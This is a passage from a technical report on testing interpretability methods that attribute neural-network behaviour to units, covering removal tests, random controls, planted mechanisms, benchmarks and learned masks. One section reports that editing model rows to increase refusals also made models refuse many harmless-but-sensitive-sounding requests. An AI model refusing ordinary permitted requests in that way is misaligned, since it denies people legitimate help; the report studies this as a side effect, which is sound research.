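Removing all subcomponents with an importance of zero raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the geometric average probability of the correct next word by about a fifth. So the supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter collectively. But a model running on 2% of its active subcomponents still produces sensible text in most cases, which a random 2% would be very unlikely to do.

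The search for harmful removals gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust to long searches, but they argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

The vocabulary also changed. A decomposition that sums to the original weights is now called "parameter-faithful". It is "mechanistically faithful" if every set of subcomponents that includes the important ones is enough to reproduce the output. This second property is much closer to the ability to predict the results of interventions. By this standard, VPD does fairly well under random removals but fails under the most damaging ones.

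### How selection and training reinforce each other

In APD, the minimality loss trains only the components selected by the score. Training makes those components better at producing the output on the current input, which should raise their scores on similar inputs and get them selected again. Braun and colleagues intend this feedback. Two components that start almost alike must diverge to specialise, and it doesn't matter which one specialises in what.

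The same process can produce a bad result that training can't undo. Suppose the network again outputs 2a + 3b, with a = 1 on half of the inputs and b = 1 on the other half, and we keep one component per input. If the components start at (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the first has the higher score on both kinds of input (1.2 against 0.8, and 1.8 against 1.2), so the minimality loss trains only the first. With a weight of 1 on the minimality loss and 0.2 on the simplicity loss (taken as the component's length), the components settle at about (1.89, 2.83) and (0.11, 0.17).

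The first component is now almost the whole network, and the second holds the small remainder that the simplicity penalty has removed from the first. Separate components, (2, 0) and (0, 3), would have a lower total loss, 0.50 compared with 0.70, but training doesn't find them because the second component is never selected for any input. The first component would shrink enough for the second to overtake it only if the simplicity weight were above about 1.8.

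The network in this example is linear, so the scores are exact and an unlucky start is enough to cause the problem. Errors in the derivative create another problem. APD normally takes its derivatives on the frozen target, so the derivatives for a given input are the same at every step of training. If saturation makes them zero for the weights that matter, a component made up of only those weights scores zero on that input throughout training. Other components are then trained instead, and learn to produce the target's output in a different way from the target. Averaging over more steps doesn't help, because the error is the same at every step.

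Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, offering two hypotheses about why SPD is more robust. The first is that wrong scores activate the wrong components, which then learn the wrong function, so a systematic error in the scores becomes a systematic bias in training. The second is that in SPD nearly every subcomponent receives some gradient on every input, even if its predicted importance is zero, which gives it a chance to recover.

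The experiments fit this account but don't test it separately, because SPD changed the selection rule, the flow of gradients, the simplicity loss and the form of the components at once. At least one of the other changes matters by itself. When Braun and colleagues restricted APD's components to rank one in each layer while keeping the derivative score and top-k selection, components in the two-layer network no longer took on two complete functions.

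Components that fall out of use are the most visible sign of reinforcement. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, components often "died" during training, after which no input could activate them, so they started with 130 components for 100 functions in the one-layer network and with 200 in the two-layer one. Ordinary top-k autoencoders have the same problem, since a latent that isn't selected receives no training from the reconstruction error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one remedy, an additional loss that trains dead latents on whatever the active ones fail to reconstruct. It adds that further evaluation is needed to find out whether the active latents correspond to features of the model.

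Adding derivatives to the selection doesn't necessarily make this worse. With 32 active latents per input, 43% of the latents in the ordinary autoencoders of Olmo and colleagues were dead, meaning inactive for five batches in a row. In the gradient version, 34% were dead. In a third type, trained to preserve the language model's output instead of the activations, 29% were. A part may also be dead for reasons other than an early mistake that became permanent. About three quarters of VPD's subcomponents fell out of use without any top-k selection, perhaps because there were more of them than the model needed.

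A direct test would change only how components are selected. In a toy network with 130 components, one could run APD twice from the same starting values, once with derivative scores and once with the exact effect of removing each component, which takes about 130 extra runs of the network per input. If the exact version found the right components more reliably, errors in the derivative would be causing failures. If both versions failed equally often, and different starting values led to different failures, the cause would more likely be the reinforcement. One could also swap the scores of two components for the first few hundred steps, then restore them. If the final components still reflected the swap, an early error would have become permanent.

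## Testing whether the selected units explain the behaviour

Even if every unit's score is accurate, the selected set may not explain the behaviour, because one unit can compensate for the removal of another. If both activations in the earlier example, L = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂), are instead 1, the loss is 0. Removing either unit alone leaves the loss at 0, so each unit has a removal effect of 0, which its derivative score of 0 correctly predicts. But removing both units raises the loss to 1.

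Either unit is also sufficient, because the loss stays at 0 if an experimenter removes the other. With ten such units, an experimenter could remove any nine without changing the loss. Integrated gradients would at least give all ten the same positive score (0.1 each, from a baseline of zero), but a top-1 selection would still keep one and discard nine that are just as good.

### Four tests in order

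A claim that a set of units explains a behaviour should go through four tests, all with the network's weights frozen:

1. Remove the selected set and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.
2. Remove everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
3. Repeat both tests with random sets that take the same number of units from each layer as the selected set does.
4. Repeat all of this on new data that played no part in the selection.

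The first two tests are more informative together than separately.

| After removing the set | After removing everything else | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour remains | The set is sufficient, and nothing else replaces it |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | The set matters but needs other units |
| Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Another set can do the same job |
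| Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears | The set contributes little |

Any one of the ten redundant units falls in the third row. Real results are usually partial, so experimenters should report how much of the behaviour disappears or remains.

The random sets must contain the same number of units from each layer as the selected set, because errors in some layers do more damage than errors in others. An error in an early layer passes through every later one. A ranking that merely avoids the early layers can therefore seem to find dispensable units without distinguishing between units in the same layer.

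The number of random sets also matters, because a selected set that is no better than a random one has a 1 in 4 chance of beating three random sets, but only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99.

### A set that works for the wrong reason

A set can pass the second test even if its units contribute nothing to the output of the intact network. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1, unit B has an activation of max(0, 1 − A), and the output is A + B. In the intact network, B is 0 and A produces the whole output of 1. If an experimenter keeps only B and sets A to 0, B rises to 1 and the output is unchanged, so B passes the test.

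Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen on a large scale. Earlier researchers had looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a network's output on one image, and treated that set as the critical path for the image. Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad algorithm to find such a set. It ranks neurons by the absolute value of activation times derivative, removes the lowest-ranked neuron whose score isn't zero, recomputes the scores and repeats. Silent neurons score zero, so the algorithm leaves them in, and some of them become active as others are removed.

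They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the intact network. A published method, which learns a multiplier for each neuron and pushes the multipliers towards zero, did much better, but when every multiplier started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it kept had still been inactive. With random starting values, its selections differed more from the neurons that were originally active.

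As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues score every neuron once, in the intact network, and keep the highest scorers. One of their two scores is again the absolute value of activation times derivative. A silent neuron always scores zero, so this method can't select one, and the absence of silent neurons doesn't show that the selection is right.

Another experiment, which gives more independent evidence, was to search for an image that maximises the network's output when only the selected neurons can work. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons removed, the sets from both scores produced recognisable figs, while the sets from the bad algorithm produced something like noise. This comparison relies on people looking at example pictures, so it is suggestive rather than precise.

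The bad algorithm and the recommended one use the same derivative score, but the bad one recomputes it after each removal and deliberately keeps silent neurons. Recomputing suits pruning, but after each removal the scores describe a network further from the intact one. A safeguard that takes little compute is to run only the selected units, record their activations, and count how many were silent on the same input in the intact network.

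### An audit of seven ranking methods

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied removal tests and random controls to five language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Their units are rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in the output of an attention or neuron layer. They removed a row by setting its weights and bias to zero. The model Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

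They compared seven ways of ranking rows:

- at random
- by average weight size
- by Wanda, adapted to whole rows
- by average absolute activation
- by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) designed for attention
- by integrated gradients with 16 steps
- by the average of a row's ranks under the last two methods.

The methods that need data used 128 short passages from Wikipedia. Eswar and colleagues then removed the lowest-ranked rows without retraining and measured perplexity on new passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

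The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column shows how stable the ranking is, measured by the rank correlation between scores from 8 passages and scores from all 128. Accuracy is the average over eight standard question sets.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 10% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 10.58 | 10.58 | 0.671 |
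| Random | – | 40,100 | 762,286 | 0.316 |
| Weight size | – | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 0.308 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 20,028 | 360,083 | 0.285 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 8,689 | 139,874 | 0.299 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 219 | 830 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 18.3 | 97.8 | 0.383 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 16.2 | 66.1 | 0.392 |

A ranking's stability shows only that more data wouldn't change it much, though researchers sometimes take it as a sign that the ranking is good. An alphabetical list of the rows would be perfectly stable but useless. Here the two most stable rankings, Wanda and average activation, did far more damage than the three less stable ones, and the same happened on Qwen3-8B, a model from another family. But a less stable ranking isn't necessarily better. LRP was less stable than integrated gradients and also worse at finding dispensable rows.

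At 30%, all these models are badly damaged, so the differences between them matter less than their size suggests. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Ranking by average activation gives roughly that perplexity, and several other rankings give a higher one. LRP gives a much lower perplexity, 830, but its accuracy is no better than after removing random rows. At 10%, ranking by integrated gradients leaves a usable model with an accuracy of 0.584, while ranking by LRP reduces accuracy to 0.325.

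Eswar and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked rows, which comes closer to testing whether a ranking explains the model's behaviour. If the ranking is good, removing these rows should do a lot of damage. Removing the top 5% raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 611,000 for LRP, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 715,000 for average activation. Average activation therefore identifies some rows that the model needs, but it wrongly ranks important rows with small activations as dispensable. The test can't separate the three methods because all three removals destroy the model, but removing fewer rows might.

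For the same reason, the validity gap isn't a reliable way to rank the good methods. Eswar and colleagues define this gap as the difference between the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows and the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows. At 30%, LRP has the largest gap because removing its highest-ranked rows gives a perplexity of 8.3 million, compared with 1.4 million for integrated gradients. At 35%, the order reverses, with 1.4 million for LRP and 1.8 million for integrated gradients.

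### Random rows from the same layers

The most informative comparison in the audit is less favourable to LRP. For each method, Eswar and colleagues counted how many of the 30% of rows it ranked lowest came from each layer, then removed the same number of rows at random from that layer.

| Rows removed (30%) | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| LRP's lowest-ranked | 830 | 724 |
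| Random, from the same layers as LRP's | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients' lowest-ranked | 98 | 229 |
| Random, from the same layers as integrated gradients' | 1,301 | 3,239 |

Removing the rows that integrated gradients picked did about 13 times less damage to perplexity than removing random rows from the same layers. Removing the rows that LRP picked did somewhat more damage than removing random ones, on both models, so LRP's large advantage over ordinary random removal seems to come from how many rows it takes from each layer rather than which ones. SNIP's scores failed a similar test, in which researchers shuffled them within layers.

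Eswar and colleagues compare both controls only with the combined ranking's 66.1, which is far better than either, so they don't draw this conclusion about LRP. They give one figure per control and no measure of spread, which weakens the evidence for it because the results of random removals can vary enormously. Removing 5% of Llama's rows at random gave an average perplexity of 5,647 over one group of three draws and 101 over another. The difference between 459 and 830 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that LRP's choices within layers helped.

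Another of their controls shows redundancy between groups of rows. About 20% of all rows are in the lowest 30% of both rankings, and removing them raised Llama's perplexity only from 10.58 to 10.73. Removing only the other rows in LRP's lowest 30%, about 10% of all rows, raised it to 28. If the two groups' effects on the loss simply added up, removing both would also give about 28. Removing both, which is LRP's full selection, gave 830, so most of the damage appears only when both groups are gone, as with the two units at the start. This assumes that Eswar and colleagues didn't top the groups up to 30%, which they don't mention doing.

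Eswar and colleagues interpret the perplexity of 28 differently. Because it is lower than the combined ranking's 66, they suggest that the rows on which the methods disagree carry more information about importance. But if that group contains only 10% of the rows, the fair comparison is with the lowest 10% of the combined ranking, which raised perplexity to only 16.2. Sets being compared should match in total size as well as in layers.

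### Making a model refuse

Damaging a model's language in general is easier than controlling one behaviour. In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. They used four models trained to follow instructions, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests about hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law.

The method works in five steps:

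1. For each request, take the logits of words that typically open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and subtract those of words that open a compliant answer ("Sure").
2. Use LRP or integrated gradients to find how much each row contributes to this difference.
3. Give a row a high score if it pushes towards compliance on harmful requests more than it does on harmless ones.
4. Lower the score of rows that are important for ordinary text.
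5. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero, between 0.5% and 15% of the total.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the intact model refused 49% of the harmful requests about hate. Editing the units selected by LRP, integrated gradients or the combined ranking raised the refusal rate to between 82% and 85%, while refusals of the matched harmless requests stayed below 2%. Editing the units selected by average activation lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to 12%.

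For LRP on this model, the researchers ran the layer-matched control three times per topic. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the edited model refused.

| Topic | LRP's rows | Random rows from the same layers, average | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult content | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Medicine | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
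| Law | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

This time LRP clearly chose the right rows and not just the right layers. Its choice of rows made no difference when the task was to preserve language in general, so a method that passes this control in one application may fail it in another. There were only three controls, but the gaps are large and appear on all five topics. The rates for LRP are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the best acceptable one. Neighbouring settings scored about 0.1 to 0.2 lower, which is too little to explain the gaps.

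Results were more mixed on new data from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests in 45 categories. The edited Llama models refused 76% to 98% of its questions about hate and crime, and Eswar and colleagues treat this as the main evidence that the edit produces real refusals and not just refusal-like openings. But in their full results, models with randomly chosen rows removed also refused 78% of the hate questions and 84% of the crime questions. For hate, LRP (94%) and the combined ranking (98%) did clearly better than random. For crime, the three methods scored 86%, 76% and 82%, so the choice of rows made no visible difference.

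The edits also had side effects that didn't show up on the matched harmless requests. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. The intact Llama model refused about 30% of them, and the edited models refused 57% to 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, originally 51%, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for the edits on hate and crime. For medicine and law, the LRP edits had to remove 10% of the rows, and the edited models solved none of the problems.

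Eswar and colleagues state that they don't test necessity. Removing rows that favour compliance can produce refusals, but that doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on those rows. The audit also omits the second test, which keeps only the selected rows and removes the rest. It doesn't cover derivative times activation either. LRP and integrated gradients are closely related to that score, but they differed so much from each other here that neither reliably predicts how it would perform.

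### Different rows, same behaviour

LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusals, but they selected mostly different rows. For each model and topic, Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows in each ranking, dividing the number of rows in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was always between 3% and 6%, compared with 0.5% for a random selection. They describe this as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, but it means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one list are also in the other, because the denominator counts the rows of both lists.

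They conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal, and that each edit changes only one of them. Yavuz similarly found that two groups of neurons with no member in common could each flip a model's answer. But low overlap between two lists is weaker evidence than testing sets that share no rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% contains about 13,800 rows, and the two lists for hate share roughly 1,500. Those shared rows might account for much of the effect. Removing only the shared rows, or only the rows unique to each list, would show whether they do.

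Two methods can select different sets of rows without either set being wrong. If the model has several routes to compliance, each method may find a different way to disrupt them. But a researcher who used only one method, and whose selected rows passed the layer-matched control, could easily have presented those rows as the only refusal mechanism. Running a second selection method and comparing the sets would expose this mistake with little extra work.

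### Planting the answer

In all the tests so far, nobody knows which units the network really uses. An experimenter can get round this by putting the mechanism there. Braun and colleagues did so with their hand-built toy network, but the idea also works on a language model:

1. Choose a small set of neurons at random.
2. Train only their weights until the model has memorised a new piece of text.
3. Run the selection method without telling it which neurons these were.
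4. Count how many of them it finds.

The score can be compared with chance. If 20 of a model's 10,000 neurons hold the planted text, 20 neurons chosen at random would include 0.04 such neurons on average.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) built a test of this kind in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* and applied it to five selection methods, including integrated gradients. They compared the results with a removal test on text that the models had memorised during their original training. The two tests ranked the methods consistently, and methods borrowed from pruning did well on both. All five methods showed some ability to find the right neurons, but even the successful ones picked neurons that also affected other memorised texts.

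The choice of what to differentiate matters a great deal in a planted test. Suppose training adjusts only the planted neurons' outgoing weights, without weight decay, until the loss on the text stops falling. By the earlier argument about finished training, the planted neurons' signed derivative scores, summed over that text, are then zero. The other neurons' weights didn't change, so their totals need not be zero. Selecting neurons by the absolute size of the total could therefore rank the planted ones last. Differentiating a logit difference, or averaging the derivative along a path, avoids this problem.

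A planted test trains new text into a few neurons and scores a method on whether it selects them. This can check whether the selected neurons are the mechanism behind a behaviour more directly than removing them can, but only for mechanisms that resemble the planted one. Ordinary training may spread a memory over thousands of neurons. The planted neurons also can't reproduce the text alone, since earlier layers must recognise the prompt and later ones must turn the result into words. The test penalises a method for selecting any of these other neurons, even though the model needs them.

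### States the network never met

A general objection to removal tests is that the network was never trained with a third of its rows outputting zero, so its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. The output might collapse because the rows were important, or because later layers received activations unlike any that occurred during training.

Eswar and colleagues answer that removing high-ranked rows should cause the same general disruption as removing low-ranked rows, so the disruption cancels when they compare the two. This assumes that the disruption depends only on the number of rows removed. But removing a row with a large, nearly constant output shifts later activations much more than removing a row whose output is close to zero, even if neither carries information about the input. The comparison with random rows from the same layers is more convincing,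 though it has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

The paper's best evidence against general confusion is that some edited models still work. After the edits on hate and crime, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity stayed within about 4 points of the intact model's, and it still answered nearly all the matched harmless requests about hate. This evidence doesn't cover the edits on medicine and law, where LRP raised perplexity to 40 and 50.

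Another response is to retrain the model after the removal so that it adapts to the change. ROAR does this to test explanations based on input features. For claims about internal units, however, retraining produces a different network, so the tests no longer apply to the original.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose preparing the model from the start for the removal of its parts. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts, to within a stated tolerance, how an intervention changes the output (agreement), and if the model has trained on the kind of state that the intervention creates (validity).

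The model Steerling-8B is trained to fill in words hidden by a special mask token. Replacing a word with that token therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on, so the change in the output is a fair measure of the word's influence. The model also computes its output through a layer of named concepts, such as sports or step-by-step reasoning. The logit of each possible next word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so the effect on the logit of changing one concept's contribution can be calculated by addition.

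Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the loss in performance seems moderate. But they guarantee valid interventions only on input words and concepts. They say this guarantee is not "a global claim about every neuron or attention head", so it doesn't cover the units that a derivative score ranks.

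One could extend the idea by switching off random units throughout training. The network would then learn to work with units missing, but perhaps only random ones, while a selection method removes units that have something in common. Training this way would also encourage the network to spread each job over several units, which would make redundancy worse. And it would produce a different network, so it wouldn't help explain an existing one.

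The objection matters less for pruning than for explanation, because an engineer who prunes a model will run it in the altered state that the test measures. To explain the intact model, it is safer to use a baseline value that the unit takes on real inputs, and to check whether the result holds under more than one such baseline.

### Knowing which unit without knowing what it represents

A unit can pass all these tests even if nobody knows what it responds to. Researchers often label a neuron in an image network by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect those pictures account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in loss and accuracy on every picture in ImageNet's validation set.

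On average, the 100 pictures that activated a channel most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of the effect of removing it. The top 15, which one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.26%, and the top 10% of pictures accounted for less than a third. The top 100 pictures mattered about eight times as much on average as a typical picture, but most of the effect came from the other pictures because there were so many more of them.

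A channel's weaker activations can also represent something different from its strongest ones. One channel in ResNet-50's last block responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A label based on the top pictures would mention only the snow, so it would not explain any effect that removing the channel had on pictures of dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, with further terms for the animals. To test a description, they use a separate model to estimate how likely each concept is to be present in a new picture, and the weighted sum of these estimates gives a predicted activation. They then replace the real activation with the prediction and measure how much the loss changes on each picture. A score of 1 means that the loss doesn't change,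 and a score of 0 means that the prediction is no better than the channel's average activation.

For the channels in ResNet-50's last block, earlier labelling methods scored between 0.014 and 0.022, and the weighted sums scored 0.073. So replacing a channel with the best available description of it still causes about 93% of the disturbance that replacing it with a constant would. Some of the shortfall may come from the list of concepts, since a channel might respond to a texture that has no name, or from the model that detects the concepts in the images.

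## Choosing between derivative scores, exact removal and learned masks

The tests in the previous section require a set of units, and the derivative is only one way to choose it. An experimenter can also remove each unit in turn, or train a mask, which has one adjustable multiplier per unit. Training pushes a multiplier towards 0 if the network can do without that unit. The compute these methods use differs by factors of thousands, but the methods that use more don't always select better units.

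### What each method costs

Suppose an experimenter scores a network's 100,000 units on 1,000 inputs. In the table, a backward pass again counts as two forward passes. The times are based on 10 milliseconds per forward pass, with no passes running in parallel.

| Method | Passes needed | Total in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative × activation | 1 forward and 1 backward per input | 3,000 | 30 seconds |
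| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 10 forward and 10 backward per input | 30,000 | 5 minutes |
| Exact removal | 1 forward per unit and input | 100 million | 12 days |
| Neuron Shapley, 10,000 samples per unit | 1 forward per sample and input | 1 trillion | 317 years |

Of these totals, only the first two are independent of the number of units. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for language models whose total is also independent of that number. The method carries the vector of the chosen output word backwards through a linearised version of the model, which takes one forward and one backward pass and no second prompt.

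When compute is limited, it is often best to filter units by derivative score before exact removal, as Kramár and colleagues do. If filtering leaves 500 of the 100,000 units, testing each by exact removal takes another 500,000 forward passes, or about 83 minutes.

Neuron Shapley is expensive because it measures each unit's effect in many different partial networks. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the Shapley value to all of a network's units at once, over every order in which one could add them:

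value of unit i = average of [V(earlier units and i) − V(earlier units)],

where V is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. Two units that can each do the whole job therefore get half the credit each.

There are too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample them. They also skip measurements once so few units remain that the network no longer works, and stop sampling a unit when it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. On an image network with 2,976 channels, ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per channel, while their version took fewer than 10,000 for most. Using 100 random inputs per sample would cut the trillion passes in the table to 100 billion, and skipping the broken networks might cut that to 10 billion, which is still 100 times as many as exact removal needs.

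In Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 channels, fixing the 10 highest-valued channels at their average outputs lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Doing the same to 20 random channels made no difference. But the high-valued channels tended to be in early layers, and the random ones were not matched to them by layer.

### A benchmark for selection methods

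Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare selection methods on the same tasks and models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has two tracks, and the circuit-localisation track tests how well a method finds the parts of a language model that matter for a task. There are four tasks:

- **Names:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
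- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Simple multiple choice:** pick the letter of an object's colour, which the question has already stated.
- **School science:** answer multiple-choice questions from an easy and a hard set.

The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues leave out unsuitable combinations of model and task, such as GPT-2 on science questions, where it gets only 3% right.

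Most methods in the benchmark score connections between attention heads and neuron layers. The evaluation then works as follows:

1. Keep the highest-scoring connections, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model.
2. Give everything outside this circuit its activations from a counterfactual prompt, such as one in which Bob gives the apple.
3. Measure the logit difference m between the answers to the two prompts, and compute f = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit).
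4. Plot f against circuit size. The area under the curve is the performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the distance from the model (CMD), where 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues call f "faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures sufficiency. They keep two scores because researchers have two aims. To find components that help with the task, they use the performance ratio and rank components by signed scores. To reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes, they use the distance and rank components by absolute scores.

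Only three combinations of task and model have results for all the main methods. Exact replacement takes too long on the larger models, and the learned mask needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics card has. Each cell below gives the performance ratio, then the distance.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
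| Derivative × difference in activation | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| Exact replacement, one connection at a time | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| Learned mask | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.03 | 1.17, 0.20 |

Integrated gradients did best overall, but by how much depends on the measure. Across the eleven combinations, counting arithmetic once, its average performance ratio was 1.56, compared with 0.93 for the derivative at a single point. The average distances were almost the same, at 0.07 and 0.08. The single derivative therefore seems good enough for finding circuits that behave like the model, although it was clearly worse on the names task with Qwen.

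Exact replacement performed best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. Exact replacement also measures each connection with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when most of them are gone. Learning a mask evaluates many connections together, but it didn't perform best either. Its ratios near 1 make sense because its training rewards matching the model's output rather than exceeding it.

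Mueller and colleagues trained one small model to use a particular circuit for the names task, so they know which connections belong to it. They score each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The single derivative scored 0.73, the learned mask 0.74 and the better of two versions of integrated gradients 0.81. Exact replacement scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank connections in the circuit below those outside it. An exact measurement of each part's effect can therefore be a poor guide to which parts belong to the mechanism.

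*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that simple changes, such as combining several methods or filtering out components whose contributions were unstable, improved results in a later competition on the same benchmark.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Training an ordinary mask involves two competing goals: preserving the output and switching off as much as possible. The weight on the second goal determines the size of the circuit, so each size needs another training run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes at once. Every component starts with a score of 0, the model's weights stay frozen, and each training step goes as follows:

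1. Draw a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Draw a pair of prompts, the original and a counterfactual one.
3. Turn each score s into a multiplier α = σ(s + c). Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the constant that makes the multipliers add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each component's output with α times that output plus (1 − α) times its output on the counterfactual prompt.
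5. Compute a loss that is low when the masked model still favours the original answer.
6. Use back-propagation to find the derivative of this loss with respect to every score, and update the scores.

For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get multipliers of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every multiplier rises with the budget k, so the larger selections contain the smaller ones. After training, the experimenter can keep the top k components for any k.

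Five thousand steps take about as much computation as 20,000 forward passes. Ten-step integrated gradients takes more than that in the earlier example. Training ordinary masks at many sizes took about 50 times as much computation as this method.

### How the first step relates to derivative scores

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to component i's multiplier. It equals the difference between the component's two outputs times the derivative of the loss with respect to the blended output, which is the familiar derivative times distance. The derivative with respect to the score is then

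∂L/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) · (gᵢ − average g),

where the average gives more weight to components whose multipliers are near ½. At the first step, all multipliers are equal, so every component's update is proportional to its derivative times distance minus the average. The important difference is that the derivative comes from the masked network, not the intact one.

The saturated example from earlier, with loss max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂) and activations of 1 and 0.2, shows why this helps. In the intact network, both derivatives are zero. With two units, k can only be 1, so both multipliers start at 0.5 and the activations become 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is now 0.4 and its slope with respect to each activation is −1, so g₁ = −1 and g₂ = −0.2, and their average is −0.6. The derivatives with respect to the scores are 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1 for unit 1 and 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.1 for unit 2. Gradient descent moves against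 these derivatives, so it raises unit 1's score and lowers unit 2's.

Each step uses one budget. In a large network, averaging over all budgets amounts to averaging over all blends of the two prompts' activations, from entirely counterfactual (t = 0) to entirely original (t = 1). Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step are proportional to integrated gradients minus their average, with each point on the path weighted by 6t(1 − t). This weight is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends, so the expected scores don't depend on the slope at the intact network, which is the only slope an ordinary derivative score uses.

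The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues' main version uses Adam, which rescales each update as AdamW does. With Adam's usual settings, the first step keeps little more than the sign of each derivative, so the proven result no longer holds. On heads and whole layers, however, plain gradient descent performed about as well as Adam.

Most of the benefit comes from the later steps. On attention heads and whole neuron layers, a variant with learning switched off had an average performance ratio of 1.33, close to the 1.30 of ten-step integrated gradients, while the full method reached 2.06. Once the scores differ, low-ranked components are mostly off during training, so the derivatives are increasingly measured on a network with only the higher-ranked components.

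The scores only rank the neurons. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every multiplier unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular rise in loss. For the same reason, the scores aren't complete in the sense that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### What 5.6 against 1.95 means

In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average performance ratio of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses secret test data, so simple memorisation can't explain the gap. But its ratio means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the selected circuits favour the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the whole model does.

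Arora and colleagues criticise this metric themselves. The logit difference has no upper limit, so high values at some circuit sizes can offset low values at others. The metric also gives most of the weight to large circuits. The range from 50% to 100% of the model makes up half of the area, while circuits of 1% or less make up under 1%. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because f rises from near 0 to 1 between 50% and 100%.

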